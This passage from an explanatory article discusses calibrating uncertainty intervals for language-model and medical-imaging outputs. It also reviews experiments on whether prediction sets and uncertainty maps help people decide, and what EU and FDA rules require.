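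Newer models still have this problem. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on analysing data with software tools. All twelve gave 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow, which calibration can correct.

### Calibrating the answers

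Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and widened the intervals with conformalized quantile regression. Observed coverage rose to the intended 99%. On a power-of-ten scale, raising an interval's upper limit by 1 makes that limit ten times as large. Even so, a score that penalises both misses and width improved by 54%. These results come from small models that are now old.

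Hobor and colleagues calibrated each model separately for each of four datasets. They divided each error by the full width of the model's original interval, and the resulting cut-off was typically between 2 and 5. They describe the new intervals as 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula extends the interval by that many widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. With a cut-off of 2, an interval from 20% to 30% would become 5% to 45%.

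Coverage then came close to 95% in most groups, but the guarantee is weak for such small calibration sets. Each set had at most 30 questions, so its largest error determined the interval width. The paper recommends at least 15 questions per group, but a finite interval with guaranteed 95% coverage needs at least 19. Widening intervals is also an inefficient way to correct a consistent bias. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median prediction was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%, so moving the intervals upwards would have helped more than widening them in both directions.

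Calibration also works on scores that language models give to other text. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals for the ratings humans would give on a scale from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and conformalized quantile regression, the intervals averaged 1.15 points wide for the factual consistency of summaries and 2.87 for their coherence. For one set of reasoning problems, they were 3.82 points wide, almost the entire scale.

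Some of the other methods had coverage as low as 69% on the reasoning problems, which had only about 200 cases per dataset. With a 90% target, the rank argument rules out an average that low over many random splits, so those methods may have used the same cases for fitting and calibration.

### Which questions are typical?

A calibration set should represent the questions that users will ask, but users of a general chatbot can ask anything. As in the email test, coverage depends on the mix of cases. Intervals with 90% coverage on a benchmark of mostly familiar topics may have much lower coverage for a doctor who asks only about specialised medicine.

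People may also ask a language model for a number because they can't find it elsewhere, whereas benchmark questions need known answers. The questions a developer can calibrate on may therefore be systematically easier than the ones users care about. A user who rephrases a question until the answer looks right introduces another form of selection.

Even with a fixed set of questions, changing the prompt can break the guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a system that answers only when it is confident enough, with a 10% limit on its error rate. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3%. Recalibrating with that prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but the system answered noticeably fewer questions. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) lists further risks for scores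 from language models, including harder prompts and new model families. Developers update their models often, and each update could require a new calibration set.

A company can avoid much of this by using the model for one fixed task. If it always extracts the same quantity from the same type of document, with the same prompt and model version, past documents can serve as calibration cases. The company would still have to check a sample of new answers in case the documents change.

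### Three conditions for a useful guarantee

The safeguard needs a stable population of cases, access to the truth and a well-defined target. The fields differ in which of these they lack:

| Output | Stable population | Available truth | Well-defined target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Mostly, but seasons and climate change | Yes, within days | Yes |
| Surrogate for a simulation | Yes, within the simulated range | Yes, from new simulations | Yes, but only the simulation's answer |
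| Predicted protein structure | Uncertain for unfamiliar proteins | Only from experiments | Not in disordered regions |
| Designed protein | No, but the engineer often knows the shift | After a laboratory test | Yes |
| Language model's number | Only for a fixed task | For some questions | Depends on the question |

A changing population is the easiest of these to handle if the developer keeps learning the true values, as in weather forecasting, or knows how the population has changed, as in protein design. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the intervals still work.

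More data can't fix a badly defined target. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million for the metropolitan area and noted that the user might have meant the city itself. That range could be right for the metropolitan area and wrong by millions for the city, so the target has to be specified before anyone can measure coverage.

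## Do people decide better when they are shown the uncertainty?

Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee can make people modestly more accurate at sorting pictures or sentences into categories, though not in every setting. Nobody appears to have tested whether guaranteed intervals help a radiologist judge a reconstructed image.

### From a valid interval to a better decision

An interval can improve a decision only if the user notices it, reads it correctly and can act on it. Take the faint lesion from earlier, whose interval included the brightness of the surrounding tissue. The radiologist first has to look at the interval, but Heckel and colleagues think a radiologist is unlikely to review both a reconstruction and its uncertainty map. The radiologist then has to realise that this overlap means the lesion may not exist. Finally, the radiologist needs an alternative to trusting the image,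 such as a longer scan.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, measure what such information is worth to an ideal user who knows all the relevant probabilities:

value = (expected loss of the best decision without the information) − (expected loss with it).

Suppose 10% of suspicious spots are false, treating a false spot as real costs 100 units, and a second scan that settles the question costs 20. Without intervals, the best policy is to treat every spot as real, at an average cost of 10. Now suppose a fifth of the spots have wide intervals, and 40% of those are false, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Rescanning only the spots with wide intervals lowers the average cost to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 6, so the intervals save 4 units per spot.

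If the second scan cost 50 units, it would no longer be worth doing even for the spots with wide intervals, because treating those as real costs 40 on average. The intervals would then be worth nothing. A real user may gain less from the intervals than an ideal one, or even do worse than without them.

### Experiments with lists of possible answers

The best evidence comes from classification, where the model gives a prediction set (a list of possible answers) instead of an interval. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid members of the public. Each participant identified either objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name refers to. They did this with no help, with the model's top three answers, or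 with a conformal prediction set. The top-three lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often, and the participants knew how often.

The table shows effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants.

| Task | Average set length | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|
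| Objects | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the top three answers. Sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Some of the benefit may come from shorter lists. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that lengthened the emotion sets to 2.77 answers on average, accuracy dropped to 56.9%. Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. People with sets also did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time.

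Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got more mixed results with 600 participants and a much harder task, choosing among 1,000 labels. Each person labelled 16 images with no help, with the model's first choice, with its top ten, or with a prediction set. Some of the images had blur, snow or frost added, so they differed from the calibration images. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the first choice, 64% with the top ten and 66% with a prediction set, but these averages combine results that differed widely.

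| Images | First choice | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, unaltered, sets averaging 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, altered | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, altered, sets averaging 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, altered, sets averaging 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did best on hard images, where the model's own ranking was unreliable, and worst on easy altered ones. In the last row, people with sets did no better than people with no help, who scored 52.2%. A set of 91 labels can be valid and still leave the reader to do nearly all the work of choosing one. Even on unaltered images, when people with sets answered wrongly, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

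Participants also overestimated how much the prediction sets helped them. Those who had the sets earned about $1 more in bonuses than those without help, but said they would pay $1.78 on average to use them again. So if doctors liked an uncertainty display, that would be weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

Prediction sets can also improve people's accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found this in two of three tasks, and calibrating each group separately widened the gap in all three. On one task, people judged images of older people less accurately with these separately calibrated sets than with no help. A likely reason is that the model is less accurate for some groups, so equal coverage requires longer sets for them, and longer sets are less useful. Separate calibration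 for patients with a rare condition could have the same side effect.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Cresswell and colleagues left regression to future work, and there is much less evidence on numerical ranges. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a project on explaining AI to ordinary users, people compared a predicted house price of 650,000 with a range of 638,000 to 662,000. Some preferred the range because it left room for bargaining or made them trust the prediction more. Others preferred a single number or a narrow range, and one complained that the range showed "too much fluctuation". A developer trying to satisfy this second group would have an incentive to show intervals that are too narrow.

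A better test would compare people's answers with the truth. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) has a suitable design. Participants estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments, saw the model's estimate with a picture of the model's own probability distribution, and then revised their figures. Showing a calibrated interval instead of that distribution would test the safeguard directly.

Small studies can show whether people understand a display, but not whether it makes them slightly more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 participants used forecasts without uncertainty, with uncertainty, and with both uncertainty and the model's past performance. With 16 people, a simple before-and-after comparison can reliably detect only effects of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than any difference between prediction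 sets and top-three lists in the 2024 trial.

### Doctors with uncertainty maps

Two searches of arXiv and two of PubMed found no study in which radiologists read reconstructed images with and without uncertainty maps. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but radiologists seldom take part in tests of reconstruction methods. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 263 studies, of which only 57 had human readers assess the images. Among the four largest families of methods, generative methods were the ones most often reported to hallucinate, yet only about 11% of the studies of them had human readers assess the images.

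The closest experiment is about outlining organs on MRI scans for radiotherapy. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025), Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues asked four experienced oncologists to correct a model's outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same outlines again, this time with a coloured map showing how much ten networks disagreed at each point.

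With the map, the oncologists made half as many changes to the prostate outline in the areas of lowest uncertainty. This was the map's main effect, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain areas. Three of the oncologists worked 14% to 33% faster, while the fourth only estimated the time. The number of changes to the rectum outline showed no clear trend.

It isn't clear whether the oncologists' decisions improved. The researchers compared the corrected outlines with the model's and with each other, not with an independent correct answer, so the missing changes could have been unnecessary or important. The oncologists always saw the map after they had already corrected every case once, and the map was uncalibrated. Ratings changed the most for the oncologist who found the map unhelpful.

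Other studies of radiologists don't isolate the effect of uncertainty. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of breast lesions, radiologists saw the model's certainty only together with a heatmap, and always after seeing the heatmap alone. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* found that the type of AI output made no significant difference to assessments of lung nodules. Seeing the AI's results tended to raise the radiologists' confidence about the nodules, which rose in 75 of the 82 assessments where it changed.

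### Reassurance in the wrong place

Uncertainty can be low exactly where a model has removed a lesion, as Mai and colleagues also warn, so low uncertainty is not a good reason to behave as the oncologists did. If radiologists responded the same way to an uncertainty map of a reconstruction, they would look less carefully at that spot than they would without the map.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, suggests that false reassurance can lead radiologists to miss far more abnormalities. Their false negative rate was 2.7% without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the study presented the AI's results. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, the false positive rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

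A narrow interval is less explicit than a report of "no abnormality", so it may well influence the radiologist less. It could also be harder to disregard, because the radiologist knows that it has a statistical guarantee but may not know that the guarantee holds only on average.

### Alarms that nobody believes

Wide intervals cause the opposite problem if they are common. In the earlier illustration, only 8% of the flags from the widest intervals marked a real hallucination. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that flags bleeding in the brain. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said the time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits.

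About half of the radiologists trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 2 of the 65 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. A hallucination alarm is useful mainly when it contradicts the radiologist, who would otherwise have believed the image. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how often radiologists dismissed correct alarms, and a radiologist who distrusts an alarm can still check it.

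Developers may be able to remove some false alarms before a doctor sees them. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes a way to tell ordinary edges from falsely detected structures by how quickly the uncertainty changes across the image. This reduced false detections for all three structures in the study, though nobody has validated the method in clinical practice. The method works on organ outlines, and it may not catch a false vessel in a reconstructed image, because the vessel may be too thin to have an interior that differs from its edge.

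### Reading 90% coverage as a 90% chance

Even specialists describe coverage as if it applied to the case at hand. In an example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of the two. But the 95% is marginal coverage, an average over all patients. Patients whose set is {B, D} might have one of those diseases only 80% of the time, if smaller sets are right more often. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers call such sets "personalized", and compare this to the common misreading of confidence intervals.

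The mistake can carry over into later reasoning. Hullman and colleagues imagine a user who starts by believing that diagnoses A, B and C have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the set {B, C} at 95%. The user might divide the 95% between B and C in the original two-to-one ratio, which gives 63% for B and 32% for C, and leave 5% for A. The coverage guarantee doesn't justify these probabilities.

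The radiologist might also mistake the coverage of the interval for a reconstructed lesion's brightness for the chance that the lesion exists. Suppose software flags 100 bright spots, of which 60 are real and 40 are invented. The intervals contain the true brightness at all 60 real spots and at 30 of the invented ones, where they are wide enough to include the brightness of ordinary tissue. Coverage among the flagged spots is then 90%, although only 60% of them are real.

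Checking whether the interval excludes ordinary tissue works better here too. If the interval excludes ordinary tissue at all 60 real spots and at the 10 invented spots where it misses the true value, then 60 of those 70 spots, or 86%, are real. This percentage depends on how common invented spots are, which the radiologist can't learn from the coverage rate.

Some evidence on how people use coverage is more encouraging. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. On average, they relied on the sets about as much as they should have. But they also saw the correct answer after every question, which radiologists rarely do, so they could learn how reliable the sets were.

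### What a decision maker can do with a guarantee

Even a user who understands coverage may not know how to act on it. Hullman and colleagues compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities, where 30% of the patients with a predicted 30% chance of a tumour have one. If a missed tumour counts as a loss of 100 and a biopsy as a loss of 10, a doctor who wants the lowest average loss should order a biopsy whenever the probability of a tumour is above 10%. The doctor can't tell from a set containing "tumour" and "harmless cyst" whether the patient's probability is above 10%. An interval has the same limitation, since it doesn't show which of the values inside it are more likely. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way for such a doctor to use a prediction set.

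Kiyani and colleagues (2025), whose work Hullman and colleagues discuss, give the best strategy for a more cautious user who wants a limit on the loss that holds with probability 1 − α and knows nothing else about the population. The user finds the worst case within the set for each action, then chooses the action whose worst case is least bad. In the example, sending the patient home could lead to a loss of 100 and a biopsy to a loss of at most 10, so the doctor orders the biopsy.

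Hullman and colleagues accept that this much caution may be reasonable for some medical decisions, but it can lead to a larger average loss. If only 2% of patients with that set had a tumour, sending them all home would give an average loss of 2 units, compared with 10 for doing a biopsy each time. With a reconstructed image, the same rule would mean a second scan whenever an interval was compatible with a dangerous lesion, even a very unlikely one.

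Doctors also have information that the model doesn't. A faint spot on a scan is more likely to be a metastasis if the patient has cancer elsewhere in the body. Coverage calculated from the scans alone may not hold for patients with that history. Calibrated probabilities have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to replace intervals with them.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people became more accurate without being told the best way to use the sets, which is a practical answer to the critique. Hullman and colleagues also see benefits that their theory doesn't capture. A list can remind a doctor of a diagnosis they would have overlooked, and set size can still indicate relative uncertainty when the guarantee no longer holds. But they note that the differences between prediction sets and simpler displays tend to be small in experiments, and that the results of one experiment shouldn't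 be used to choose a coverage level or method elsewhere. Systems that automatically extend a scan or withhold an image don't depend on how a person reads an interval, but people still have to choose the rules these systems follow.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must achieve appropriate accuracy and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also give users the information needed to interpret the output, and enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance, including in relevant subgroups, and explain the device's outputs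 and limitations to users, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

Neither text requires a coverage guarantee. A manufacturer could report coverage as one of its accuracy metrics, but it could instead report average figures for the whole device, such as how many lesions readers find with it. Those averages help a hospital decide whether to buy the device, but they don't help a radiologist judge which parts of a particular scan may be wrong.

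Commercial reconstruction tools such as Deep Resolve Boost give the radiologist a finished image, and no cleared product appears to display a guaranteed interval with it. The conformal method described above for organ outlines can't be applied directly to commercial systems, because it needs the network's internal scores. Reconstruction may be easier, because the networks that Giannakopoulos and colleagues trained to predict interval widths need only the reconstructed image. A hospital could therefore in principle add intervals to a commercial tool without the manufacturer's help. It would need its own full scans for training and calibration, and would have to recalibrate whenever an update changed the images.
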